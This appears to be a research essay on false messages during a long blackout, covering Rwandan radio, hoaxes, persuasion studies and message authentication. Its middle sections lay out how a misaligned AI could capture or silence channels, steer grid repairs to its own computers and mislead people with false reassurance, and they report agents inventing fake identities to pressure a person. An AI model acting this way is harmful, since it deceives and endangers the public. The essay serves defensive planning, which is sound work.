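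RTLM also used true claims to persuade listeners. The government did intend to let killers go unpunished and keep what they looted, and militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide. A Hutu man who understood the station's purpose could still learn from it that joining was safe and refusing was dangerous. He also knew that his neighbors were hearing the same thing, which would matter to anyone willing to join an attack only if others did. This may be why militia violence rose sharply only in villages where much of the area had reception, although the estimates for that pattern are imprecise.

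### False alarms in Quito, Israel and Lancaster

On the evening of 12 February 1949, Radio Quito, in Ecuador's capital, interrupted a music program to report that Martians had landed and were approaching the city. The broadcast was an adaptation of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, but the station had not made this clear to listeners. Actors played officials, including a government minister, and gave instructions for defending the city. Frightened people ran into the streets.

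The worst violence began after the station admitted that the story was fiction. An angry crowd attacked and burned the building that Radio Quito shared with its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, while staff were still inside. Troops eventually restored order. Estimates of the death toll range from about six to 20. The broadcasters wanted a dramatic success and meant their listeners no harm, so no hostile party controlled the channel. But the attack shows that exposing a false message can itself lead to violence if the people it deceived know who deceived them and can reach the building.

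In June 2025, during Israel's 12-day war with Iran, people in Israel received text messages that appeared to come from the Home Front Command, the military body that tells civilians when to take shelter. Some messages reportedly told people to stay away from public shelters because of a possible terrorist attack there, and others reportedly claimed that fuel supplies would stop. Israeli officials said the messages were false, and Israeli security specialists suspected Iran. Staying away from shelters could have been fatal, because Iranian missiles were hitting Israeli cities. It is unclear whether anyone followed the advice. Israelis were also getting instructions to take shelter from sirens, official apps, radio and television.

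The third case involved a picture with no official sender. A small earthquake shook Lancashire, in northwest England, late on 3 December 2025. Soon afterwards, an image circulated on social media that seemed to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. The image appears to have been made or altered with artificial intelligence. Network Rail, which runs the track, learned of it at about 12:30 a.m. and stopped trains from crossing until staff had inspected the bridge. They found no damage, and the line fully reopened at about 2 a.m. The hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight trains.

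### Why people act on a false message

Several of these messages were persuasive because they carried a trusted name. Ecuadorians knew Radio Quito as a news station, and the texts in Israel used the name of the Home Front Command. In Rwanda, listeners considered RTLM a credible source of news but distrusted Radio Rwanda, which had told them little about the civil war. On the morning after the president's death, Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music while RTLM reported on what was happening, so people who wanted news had a strong reason to listen to the hostile station.

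A message also has more influence when people have nothing to compare it with. Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM's effect was about half as large in places where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher, and he found a similar pattern for literacy. Rwanda had at least 30 newspapers that did not side with the government parties, and people who could read may have used them to check what they heard. Schooling could also have made people more critical, or reflected some other local difference, so this evidence is only suggestive. Israelis in 2025 had far more sources than Rwandan villagers, which may explain why the false texts had no clear effect.

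People may act on a report from a source they don't trust if it fits what they already fear. Network Rail staff didn't have to believe an anonymous picture to stop the trains. An earthquake had just shaken the area, so damage was plausible. A train crossing a broken bridge could kill many people, while stopping the trains after midnight caused little disruption. As with the dam-break rumor in Port Jervis, it made sense to act on even a small chance that the report was true. But in Lancaster, staff could settle the question within about 90 minutes by looking at the bridge. After a widespread failure, with no phones and few inspectors, a similar picture could close a line for days.

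In Rwanda, the Tutsi-led rebel army that had invaded in 1990 gave many Hutu a real enemy to fear, and RTLM told them that every Tutsi was part of that enemy. Propaganda seems to work less well where people do not already feel the fear or hatred it appeals to. Danning cites research by Maja Adena and colleagues, who found that Nazi radio led to more denunciations of Jews in parts of Germany with a long history of antisemitism and fewer where antisemitism had historically been weak.

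He also cites a study of Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio after the two countries had been at war. Villagers with better reception were more likely to support extreme nationalist parties in Croatia. In the persuasion model, a channel that nobody believes has the same effect as silence. But hearing the other side's radio seems to have made these villagers more hostile to that side, so a station that fails to persuade its listeners may still increase the risk of conflict.

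## How a misaligned AI could change the outcome

In Rwanda, the people behind the radio station RTLM needed presenters, technicians and an army on their side. A misaligned AI might be able to run a hostile channel with little human help, but it would need working computers and communication links in a region where most equipment has stopped working.

### What the scenario assumes

Suppose power fails across several countries for weeks. Most phones and home connections stop working within a day or so. The channels that survive include battery and car radios, a few masts with generators, satellite links, police and power companies' own radio networks, and word of mouth. An AI could shut down or take over any of these except word of mouth, which it could influence only by giving people something to repeat.

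The AI also has to keep running. Large models run in data centers, whose backup generators usually have enough fuel for a few days at most without deliveries. This is easiest to solve if the computers are outside the affected region, since neighboring areas may still have power, as France did during the Iberian blackout. If the collapse is worldwide, the AI needs its own power plant and people or robots to maintain it.

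For this comparison, the AI's goal matters much more than whether it caused the collapse or is taking advantage of it. If its goal is to avoid being switched off, stopping governments from coordinating may be enough, and silence would do that. If it depends on the public grid, it has reason to let repairs go ahead in an order that suits it, which requires communicating with the repair crews. If it aims to kill as many people as possible, the better option depends on what people would do if they heard nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that an AI could contribute to a catastrophe without being hostile or intending harm. Continued operation and access to resources can be useful for almost any goal.

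An AI could also combine the two options by shutting down most channels and keeping the one it controls. People would then have no other source to compare that channel with, much like the Rwandan villagers who could not read a newspaper.

### Who has discussed it

Michael Vermeer's team at RAND, an American research organization, tried to find a way for an AI to kill every human being through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Engineered pathogens or very powerful greenhouse gases could in principle kill everyone, but only through a deliberate and immensely difficult effort. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

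Vermeer writes that the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. It would need this last ability because some people would still be alive after society began to collapse, and it would have to take further action against them. The team did not study collapse for its own sake, because a collapse that some people survive is not extinction. Vermeer discusses persuasion as a way to recruit helpers, and leaves open how it could affect millions of people during a blackout.

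*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI already in control could make people kill one another and would have no need to hurry. An AI with that much control wouldn't need a blackout. The argument assumes the AI already has power over people, which an AI exploiting a blackout would have to gain by taking over a communication channel.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four RAND exercises that come closer to the scenario here. In each, a dozen or so officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through networks worldwide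 and taking over factories. Many players said the country would need secure communications and backup systems it lacked.

In the exercises, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan if China had attacked, but to work with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI had, and they did not think they could do both. A false but convincing report about who was responsible could therefore have done serious damage by leading them to choose the wrong response. The exercises didn't test this, because the AI in them never communicated with anyone. The players also considered shutting down digital systems to contain the AI agents, so a government might itself cause a communication breakdown.

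*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that an AI could prevent a government or a company board from meeting and making decisions by freezing communications or transport. This could happen through a simple fault. The paper's example is a December 2025 incident in which an AI agent accidentally deleted and rebuilt part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. That part was a tool for tracking cloud bills, so the incident is better evidence that an agent can break things by accident than that it could cut off a country's communications.

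Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from serious disruption to extinction needs its own evidence. They say a communications failure does not by itself imply that everyone dies, because people live in many places and some can adapt. None of these works compares losing a communication channel with having it captured, or tests how false messages would affect relief, repair or people waiting at home. Any comparison has to combine tests of AI under normal conditions with evidence from disasters that did not involve AI.

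### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

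In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. The humans did less well:

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a 1,154-person persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |

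The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They still finished about four points behind the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing longer messages faster. It sent an average of 294 words at a time, almost instantly, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

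Most channels that survive a collapse are slow. A radio presenter reads about 150 words a minute, so a 300-word message takes two minutes to broadcast, and a single text message holds 160 characters, or roughly 30 words. An AI would face the same limits, so it would probably persuade each person about as well as a skilled human would. But it could persuade many more people, because with enough computing power and working links it could hold thousands of conversations at once, while a human can hold only one.

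Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. But these claims concerned national policy, which is hard to check during a short chat, while people can check a claim that the water is back on by turning on the tap. The AI's lead over the human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, which suggests that local knowledge would help people resist an AI's persuasion.

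Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again. That decline would give little protection in an emergency, because people decide within hours or days whether to stay or leave.

The fourth experiment measured what people did by letting them give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The difference is large, but giving up some of a £1 bonus is very different from abandoning a home. The participants had also all volunteered to chat with a stranger for money, whereas people in a crisis mostly turn to people they know.

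### Feeds, false crowds and chatbots

A hostile actor can influence people just by choosing what they see first. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested this on X with a browser extension that reordered people's own feeds for a week. Some participants saw more posts that expressed hostility to the opposing political party or to democratic norms, and others saw fewer. The reordering changed how people felt about the opposing party. The study measured feelings, not violence, and few people would have a social media feed after a collapse. But whoever runs a radio station or a switchboard also decides which true reports to pass on. In the persuasion model, the hostile operator could double the number of evacuations without telling a lie.

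Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* of groups of AI agents that pose as many people and coordinate what they say. Their paper, which *Science* published in 2026, is an argument and does not measure any effects. Such a swarm would mainly influence what people think others believe. A man who doubts that the next town is arming may still pick up a gun if 20 apparent neighbors seem convinced that it is. After a network failure, though, he would talk to most of his real neighbors in person, and 20 strangers on a screen would stand out.

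Some evidence suggests that AI agents will invent identities without being told to. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its security tests had used fake identities to pressure a real person. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the person refused and that investigators found no resulting harm. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters, and it cannot yet tell how far they treated the situation as real. The incident shows that agents can attempt this kind of deception, but it is weak evidence of how often it would work.

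Few people depend on chatbots for news so far. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use one for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and that 1% call it their main source. According to the University of Oxford, the survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and was conducted online, so it leaves out people who are offline. Use is highest among the youngest adults (17%) and lowest among the oldest (5%). Press Gazette notes that use isn't rising in Britain or the United States.

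Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable, so a captured chatbot could vouch for false reports as well as produce them. In the 27 markets surveyed on this question, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% always or often clicked through to the original source, so more than half of these users don't usually check it.

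In a blackout, most people would lose access to chatbots when they lost their signal. They would also lose the sources they use most, which all need mains power or a data connection. Social media and video networks reach 54% of people, television 52%, and news websites 51%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Reliance on chatbots would matter more before a collapse, while people are deciding how to prepare, or in a partial failure that leaves some phones working.

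### An honest channel, silence and manipulation compared

In this table, "evidence" means that something comparable has happened, though never with an AI controlling the channel. "Inference" means that the effect seems likely but nobody has observed it in a comparable case.

| Outcome | Honest channel | Silence | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | Evidence: corrections did not stop the run on toilet paper in Japan and may have added to it. | Inference: people judge by queues and bare shelves, so a run can start without any message. | Inference: one false report that everyone hears could start a run on a particular product. |
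| Flight | Evidence: denials stopped 17 of the people interviewed in Port Jervis from leaving. | Inference: more people flee from false rumors, and others never hear a true warning. | Inference: a trusted sender could drive people out or keep them in danger. |
| Violence | Evidence: broadcasts to fighters in the Lord's Resistance Army reduced deaths. | Evidence, mixed: shutdowns may increase riots, while phone coverage raised violence in Africa and lowered it in Iraq. | Evidence: RTLM probably increased killing in Rwanda, by a disputed amount. |
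| Relief | Inference: people learn where to find water, and aid groups learn where to take it. | Evidence: community kitchens in Sudan closed when they could not receive payments. | Inference: false reports could keep aid away, as a rumor about militiamen briefly did after Hurricane Helene. |
| Repair | Inference: crews learn where the faults are and which to fix first. | Inference: crews have to search for faults and struggle to coordinate a restart. | Evidence, on a small scale: a fake picture of a damaged bridge held up trains in Lancaster. |

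Violence is the only outcome with evidence in all three columns, but the studies still can't show whether silence or manipulation is worse. The Indian study measured riots in the week after a shutdown and the Rwandan study measured prosecutions after a genocide, so the sizes of their effects can't be meaningfully compared.

An honest channel can still be wrong, since officials in a collapse may know little more than the public does.

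### False reassurance

A false message that keeps people where they are may kill more of them than a false alarm. In past disasters, people have readily obeyed instructions to stay that were honest mistakes. When the South Korean ferry *Sewol* was sinking in April 2014, the crew repeatedly told passengers to stay where they were. Of the 476 people on board, 304 died, most of them pupils from one school. At Grenfell Tower in London in June 2017, the fire service was still advising residents to stay in their flats more than an hour after the fire had begun to climb the outside of the building. Seventy-two people died, and the public inquiry concluded in 2019 that an earlier evacuation would probably have saved lives.

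In a long blackout, the danger would usually build up more slowly. Take a household in a city without running water that has enough to drink for six days. The nearest working supply is two days away on foot. If W is the number of days its water will last and T is the length of the journey, the last safe time to leave is

W − T = 6 − 2 = 4

or the end of day four. A household that hears nothing can see its bottles emptying, and many would leave with a day to spare. If it hears on day one that the water will be back the next morning, it finds out on day two that this was wrong and still has time to go. But if it believes a promise that it can't check until day five, it learns the truth too late.

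In this example, false reassurance is worse than silence because people who hear nothing know they lack information. The household could protect itself by deciding on the first day when it will leave, and keeping to that date unless water arrives.

Such a message would be hard to recognize as hostile, because advice to stay is often right. Many of those who died fleeing Hurricane Rita would have been safer at home. A station controlled by a misaligned AI could broadcast the same advice on the same evening as one run by honest operators, but only the honest operators would change it when conditions changed.

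### Misdirected repair

Power engineers restart a dead grid in stages, beginning with plants that can start without outside electricity and then joining small working areas one by one. Control rooms, power plants and field crews have to communicate constantly during this process, so a communication breakdown slows every stage.

False reports could slow it down too, but not necessarily by more. Suppose that there are 100 faults and five crews, and that each repair takes a crew one day. With accurate reports, the work takes

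100 × 1 ÷ 5 = 20 days

In silence, the crews also have to find the faults. If that adds half a day for each one, the work takes

100 × 1.5 ÷ 5 = 30 days

Now suppose that the reports keep coming, but a hostile party has added 100 false ones, each of which wastes half a day. The total is

(100 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 30 days

which is the same as in silence. With 300 false reports it would be 50 days, but the crews would probably notice long before then. Once they ignore the reports and search for themselves, they are back to working as they would in silence, so the extra cost of the deception is the time they lost before they caught on.

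This limit fails if a false report leads to damage that crews can't quickly undo. Power companies often wait more than a year for a new large transformer, so a single mistake could do far more harm than a wasted trip. It also fails if the reports are true but the order of work is wrong. An AI that needed electricity could send crews to the lines that supply its own computers before those that supply hospitals and water pumps. People without water would wait longer, but the crews would have little reason for suspicion because the faults would be real and the repairs would succeed. The AI would have to communicate with the crews to steer repairs this way, so it may have more reason to keep their channels open than to close them.

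### Why manipulation could be worse than silence

An AI could tell each district a different story. RTLM broadcast the same program to everyone in range, and rumors in 1789 adapted to local fears only as people retold them. An AI with separate channels to different places could tailor its messages to local fears from the start. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that people may come to trust AI companions as friends, through whom a hostile party could reach them individually. The evidence that tailoring works is weaker than this concern suggests. An earlier study by Hackenburg's group, published in *Science* in 2025, found that adapting arguments to the individual added little to an AI's persuasiveness. Tailoring might matter more when the message concerns a particular street or family.

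An AI that controlled several channels would also undermine the usual way of checking a warning, which is to ask a second source. If two independent sources each give a false alarm on one evening in ten, both give one on the same evening only one evening in 100. If the same party writes both messages, both are false on one evening in ten, and the second source adds nothing. Authentication, which checks that a message comes unaltered from its stated sender, would help only if the real sender were still honest.

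People might be slow to discover that a misaligned AI had taken over a channel they trusted. If the channel had gone silent, they would know that they lacked information and could ration water, post a lookout or send someone to the next town. They might do none of this while they believed they were informed. The AI could keep their trust for a long time by broadcasting mostly true and useful information, such as correct opening times for food depots, and misleading them only about when to leave.

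### Why manipulation might add little

Most people would be hard to reach. Many phones lost their signal within hours in the Iberian blackout, and in a longer blackout most would also run out of charge within a few days. Battery radios would keep working, but broadcasts can't be used for long individual conversations or to send each household a different message.

People who heard a false message would usually discuss it with others they knew. Most of the convicted killers whom Straus surveyed in Rwanda said they were recruited in person, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than someone people already know and trust. But neighbors also pass on false stories in good faith, so an AI that reached one respected person in a village might not need to reach the others.

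Events would contradict many false claims within hours. A station can't persuade people for long that the water is running when their taps are dry. False claims about distant places or future dates would be more persuasive, and people without news also get these things wrong on their own.

A misaligned AI's need for energy and hardware also limits what it could do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, points out that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for both, and suggests that superhuman persuasion could give it influence over the people who provide them. That may be plausible while society still works, but after a collapse, an engineer it had persuaded would still need fuel, spare parts and food. A data center that still had power during a blackout would also be easy to find.

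Finally, many people would die whatever the radio told them. Take a city of a million people where the loss of clean water, food and medical care kills 50,000. Suppose that half the population can hear a captured channel, half of those believe it, and it changes what a fifth of the believers do. If that change raises their risk of death by five percentage points, the channel kills

1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 2,500

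people, which adds 5% to the toll. But if these people could have reached safety, and staying raises their risk by 45 points, the number is 22,500, which adds 45%. All of these figures are invented. They show that manipulation would matter most where people still had a good way out, and least where nobody did.

Neither option would easily reach everyone. A remote village with its own well and food but no working receiver would lose little from silence and could not hear a captured channel. An AI that aimed at extinction would still need a physical means of killing the people there, as Vermeer's list of requirements implies.

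## How people can check messages in a collapse

A battery radio can bring news to a household that has been cut off, but its owner can't tell from a voice alone whether the BBC or somebody else controls the transmitter. Some safeguards that work well when channels are down don't help when a hostile party has taken one over.

### Restoring contact

If power failed across all of Great Britain, official health advice would reach the public only by radio, according to the UK Chief Medical Officers' *Public health advice from UK CMOs during a national power outage* (2025). In November 2026, the BBC described its plan for such a failure. According to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie se pregătește pentru „Black Sky”*, about 100 staff would run an emergency studio with enough fuel, water and food for three days. Diesel generators would power the FM transmitters, and reporters in regional emergency centers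 would send in news from vehicles with satellite equipment. If the satellite phones failed too, staff would meet at prearranged places. London Business News' *Britain prepares for the unthinkable* instead says 100 people know the full plan, so one of the reports may have misreported the figure.

The plan leaves little time to spare. A BBC source told the Bulgarian newspaper Sega (2026) that planners first assumed five to seven days without power, but the grid operator now expects to restore it in two or three. If the restart took four days, the generators would need more diesel or broadcasts would stop again. The operator's estimate is untested because Britain's national grid has never shut down completely in its 75 years, according to the Cabinet Office statement in UA.News' *BBC prepares emergency radio studio for blackout*.

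The choice of FM is supported by a smaller failure in December 2015, when a flood cut off Lancaster's electricity but FM radio and copper landlines kept working. One local station stayed on the air with an emergency generator and used a landline to gather news. Far fewer homes and studios have copper lines now.

The main ways of restoring contact do worse when the speaker may be hostile:

| Channel | Against silence | Against a captured channel |
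|---|---|---|
| Battery radio | Reaches anyone with a receiver while the transmitters have fuel. | Weak: listeners know only the frequency and the voice, and software can copy a voice. |
| Cell broadcast (phone alerts) | Reaches every compatible phone near a working mast at once. | Weak: phones display an alert as official without checking who sent it. |
| Satellite link | Works without local masts for the few who own a terminal and can power it. | Partial: encryption protects the connection, but the person at the other end may be an impostor. |
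| Amateur radio | Lets volunteers reach distant regions with very little power. | Partial: regular contacts may recognize each other, but anyone can use a stolen call sign. |

### The Byzantine generals problem

Comparing reports from several people seems like a way to catch a liar. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out how many people this takes. They imagined generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

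The same problem can arise with drinking water. Suppose an engineer at the waterworks tells two villages, A and B, whether the water is safe, and one of the three may be lying. The engineer tells A that the water is safe. A messenger from B then reports that the engineer told B it was unsafe. A knows that either the engineer or B is lying but can't tell which.

Village A should believe the engineer if he is honest. But the situation looks the same to A if the engineer is the liar, so any rule that makes A believe an honest engineer also makes it believe a dishonest one. The same applies to village B. A dishonest engineer can therefore get one village to drink the water while the other refuses it, and no amount of discussion between them is sure to help. Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already proved this for computers in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). The result surprised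 engineers who had assumed that three machines could cope if one of them was faulty.

Adding a third village, C, solves the problem. Each village tells the other two what it heard from the engineer, then follows the majority of the three reports it has. If the engineer honestly says "safe" but C tells the others it heard "unsafe", A and B each have two reports of "safe" and one of "unsafe", so both drink. If the engineer is the liar, all three villages are honest and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

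In general, coping with m liars takes at least 3m + 1 parties, so more than two thirds must be honest. It also takes a lot of messages. With seven parties and two possible liars, the last round alone requires

6 × 5 × 4 = 120

messages, which is easy for computers but not for villages that rely on cyclists.

Unforgeable signatures make the problem much easier, and three parties are then enough. If the engineer signs "safe" for village A and "unsafe" for village B, the villages can compare messages and see that he has contradicted himself. Both can then follow a rule they agreed on earlier, such as boiling the water. If he is honest and signs only "safe", B can't produce a signed "unsafe" message.

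If every message to a village passes through a liar, he can't alter a signed warning without being detected, but he can withhold it. A village with two roads out could send someone along each to check for messages he held back.

Without signatures, the method also assumes that people know who sent each message. Neighbors who meet in person know this, but people reading messages on a screen may not. A misaligned AI that posed as 20 households could outvote ten real ones, so a majority is useful evidence only when each message comes from a different person.

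### What a signature can't prove

Authentication can show who sent a message, but the sender may still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues make a similar point about computers. Their method ensures that all the working processors use the same input, but that input may be meaningless. Their remedy is to take important readings from several separate instruments. For the villages, that would mean a second water test by somebody with a different kit.

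Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 and the Home Ministry's wireless message about Koreans in 1923 both came from real government agencies, so signatures would only have made them more convincing. A misaligned AI could also steal an agency's signing key, or take control of the agency's computers and use the key there, and its false messages would then pass signature checks.

An attacker can also copy a genuine signed message and send it again later. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend numbering messages so recipients can recognize old ones. In April 2017 somebody set off all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas late at night, apparently by imitating or replaying the radio signal that controls them.

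Households need a check that works offline. A phone can verify a digital signature without a network if it has some charge left and already holds the sender's public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not create one. This protects text or data, but someone listening to a voice on a transistor radio can't do the calculation by hand. Giving every home a printed secret password wouldn't help either, because the hostile party could read it too.

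Passwords are more useful in small groups than in public broadcasts. A family can agree on a word that any message about leaving home must contain, and two villages can do the same for their messengers. For a public broadcast, people may have to check the claim instead of the speaker. If the radio announces that a water tanker will be at the school at noon, someone can go and look. A claim about a dam 40 miles away is much harder to check.

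### Authentication in public alert systems

Most public alert systems verify the sender for only part of an alert's route. In the United States, an authorized agency digitally signs its alert and sends it to a central router run by FEMA, which passes it to phone companies and broadcasters. Phones don't receive a signature they could check. In 2019, Gyuhong Lee and colleagues estimated that four portable one-watt transmitters could send a fake presidential alert to about 90% of the phones in a 50,000-seat stadium.

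The newer 5G networks have not solved this. *You have been warned* (2022) describes ways to forge alerts and suppress real ones on their warning systems. *From Spoofing to Trust* (2026) proposes a defense called cross-cell verification, which relies on a phone being able to receive signals from more than one mast. This could expose a single fake mast, but after a power failure there may be no second mast to compare it with. Phones that have lost their network also search for any signal they can find, which would make them more likely to connect to a fake mast. Cross-cell verification would not stop an attacker who controlled the alert office itself, since every mast would then repeat the false message.

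Broadcast alerts have had simpler weaknesses. In February 2013, intruders broke into the alert equipment of a television station in Great Falls, Montana, and broadcast a warning that the dead were rising from their graves. Investigators blamed unchanged factory passwords.

According to Hindustan Times (2026), the US alert test planned for 17 November 2026 was meant to check whether radio and television companies could receive a national message and pass it on in English and Spanish. It did not include phones, which the previous national test had covered in 2023. A test like this can find stations that would fail to broadcast a real warning, but it can't show whether the public would recognize a false one.

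### What an official correction should say

The toilet paper shortage in Japan suggests that a bare denial can leave people worried about what others will do. A better correction would give them facts they can plan around. In the town of 10,000 households whose shops hold 30,000 units of food, an announcer could say something like this:

> The shops have three days' food for every household. Each household can buy three days' worth, and the shops will mark your card when you do. The next truck is due on the morning of the fourth day. We will tell you at six this evening whether it has left the depot.

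The announcement doesn't mention the rumor. The purchase limit gives people reason to believe that there will be food left for them even if their neighbors rush to the shops. Anyone who doubts the rest of the announcement can visit a shop or ask a relative at the depot. If the town had food for only two days, the announcer should say so and set a lower limit, because shoppers would soon discover that a reassurance was false.

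The promise of an update at six lets listeners learn something from silence. Lamport and colleagues point out that a recipient can notice a missing message only if it was due by a certain time and both sides' clocks roughly agree. A listener who hears nothing at six knows that something has gone wrong at the station, whereas one told to expect news "soon" may wait all night. But a hostile operator could also keep to the schedule, so an update that arrives on time doesn't prove who is speaking.

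Existing scripts do only some of this. The UK Chief Medical Officers' *Food and nutrition* (2025) tells listeners that most people come to no serious harm from eating less for a few days, and advises them to eat chilled food first. This could reduce the rush to the shops. But it gives no time for the next bulletin, promising only to repeat the advice "regularly" and provide more "in the coming days", and it includes no information about stocks or deliveries. Another official would have to announce deliveries, since doctors are not the obvious people to do so.

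The speaker also identifies themselves only by name and title. Because the script is public, anyone who printed it beforehand could notice a change, but an impostor could also read it aloud to gain trust and then add a false instruction about water.

Forecasting when the power will return is riskier than promising an update. 1News' *BBC prepares secret radio scripts in case of winter blackouts* (2022) quotes an earlier BBC draft in which the announcer passes on the government's hope of restoring power within 36 to 48 hours. A listener might reasonably ration water to last two days. If the power is still off on the third day, that household has less water and less reason to believe the next message. It would be safer to tell people that nobody knows yet when power will return and that they should plan for a longer outage.

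There is little direct evidence about which alert wording works in a real collapse. Lambropoulos and colleagues asked 854 American smartphone users how they would use their phones in an imagined weather disaster. Each saw either one of seven alerts asking people to free up the network or no alert. Plain information reduced expected video use the most, while an alert that threatened punishment persuaded the fewest people to give up every data-heavy activity. In a real disaster, people trying to find their children may not behave as they predicted in an online survey.

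### The campaigns of 2026

Britain's "Be Ready" preparedness campaign of October 2026 asks households to prepare for three days without essential services. International Business Times UK's *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks* (2026) lists its advice, which includes keeping three liters of drinking water per person per day, a battery or wind-up radio, and written copies of important phone numbers. The campaign also encourages neighbors to exchange contact details and discuss how to help each other. Households should check their cupboards first and add missing items gradually, which makes a run on the shops less likely. Eastern Eye's *UK households urged to stock up on food and water* adds that people should write down the frequencies of the stations they rely on. This costs nothing and makes it harder for a new station to pass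 as a familiar one, but it doesn't protect against someone taking over the real transmitter.

Few UK adults consider their household well prepared for an emergency. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* questioned 10,791 adults between February and May. Of these, 13% considered their household largely or totally prepared, and 10% said the same of their local community. Thirty-five percent thought a local power cut of three days or more was likely within two years. The survey used online panels, so it probably underrepresents people who rarely use the internet and might depend most on radio.

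The campaign seems to have persuaded some people to buy radios. London Business News cites a 160% rise in radio sales at the retailer Robert Dyas from the previous week. informitv's *Broadcast role in national resilience* (2026) mentions a reported fivefold increase in demand for emergency radios and shortages of popular models. During a blackout, anyone without a radio would have to borrow one or listen with a neighbor, as many people in Spain apparently did in 2025.

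People also used the preparations to spread rumors. The Journal found posts that cited the BBC's backup operation and the government's emergency planning as evidence for the rumored blackout of 19 November. The invented date was probably more believable because the preparations were real. In the United States, FEMA had to explain that there was "no secret emergency" behind its alert test.

According to The Straits Times' *UK makes quiet shift to prepare for supply chain shortages* (2026), ministers published the guidance quietly to prevent panic buying. This may have been a mistake, since people who first see official advice in a frightening post have little context for it. Announcing each campaign or test with its date, its purpose and a plain explanation of why it is happening now would help, though some people would still read the announcement as a hint of trouble.

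American officials created a different problem when they tried to calm the public. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that he was not stockpiling and that people should not worry unless they saw him worry. The government still advised people to keep at least three days of food and water, but a listener could take Mullin to mean that even this was unnecessary.

Nobody can remotely alter a printed booklet once it is in someone's home, which gives it an advantage over all these messages. Ireland planned to post about 2.2 million copies of an emergency booklet from 21 September 2026, according to Leitrim County Council's *Be Emergency Ready Toolkit Lauched* (2026). In Britain, a Conservative politician argued that the government's campaign would "fall flat" without a pamphlet for every household, and PoliticsHome's *Tories draw up plans for household emergency planning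 pamplet* describes a draft. People can use a booklet to learn how to purify water and where to find official news, but not to check whether a new warning is true. Forged copies could also arrive before the collapse, although people could still check them then.

### Rumor control centers

After the riots of 1967, American cities began opening telephone lines where people could check rumors. Chicago's Commission on Human Relations ran one of the earliest. The Kerner Commission recommended them in 1968, and dozens of cities adopted them. A resident who had heard that a gang was coming across the river could call, and staff would ask the police and other agencies and tell the caller what they had found. Calls in Chicago rose sharply after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968.

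The call totals show that people wanted somewhere to ask about rumors, but they don't show that the centers prevented violence. Cities tended to open centers when they expected trouble, so simply comparing them with other cities would be misleading. Staff also relied heavily on the police for information, and the police could be wrong, as many were about snipers in Newark and Detroit. Residents who distrusted the police had less reason to call. Many centers closed within a few years as calls dwindled.

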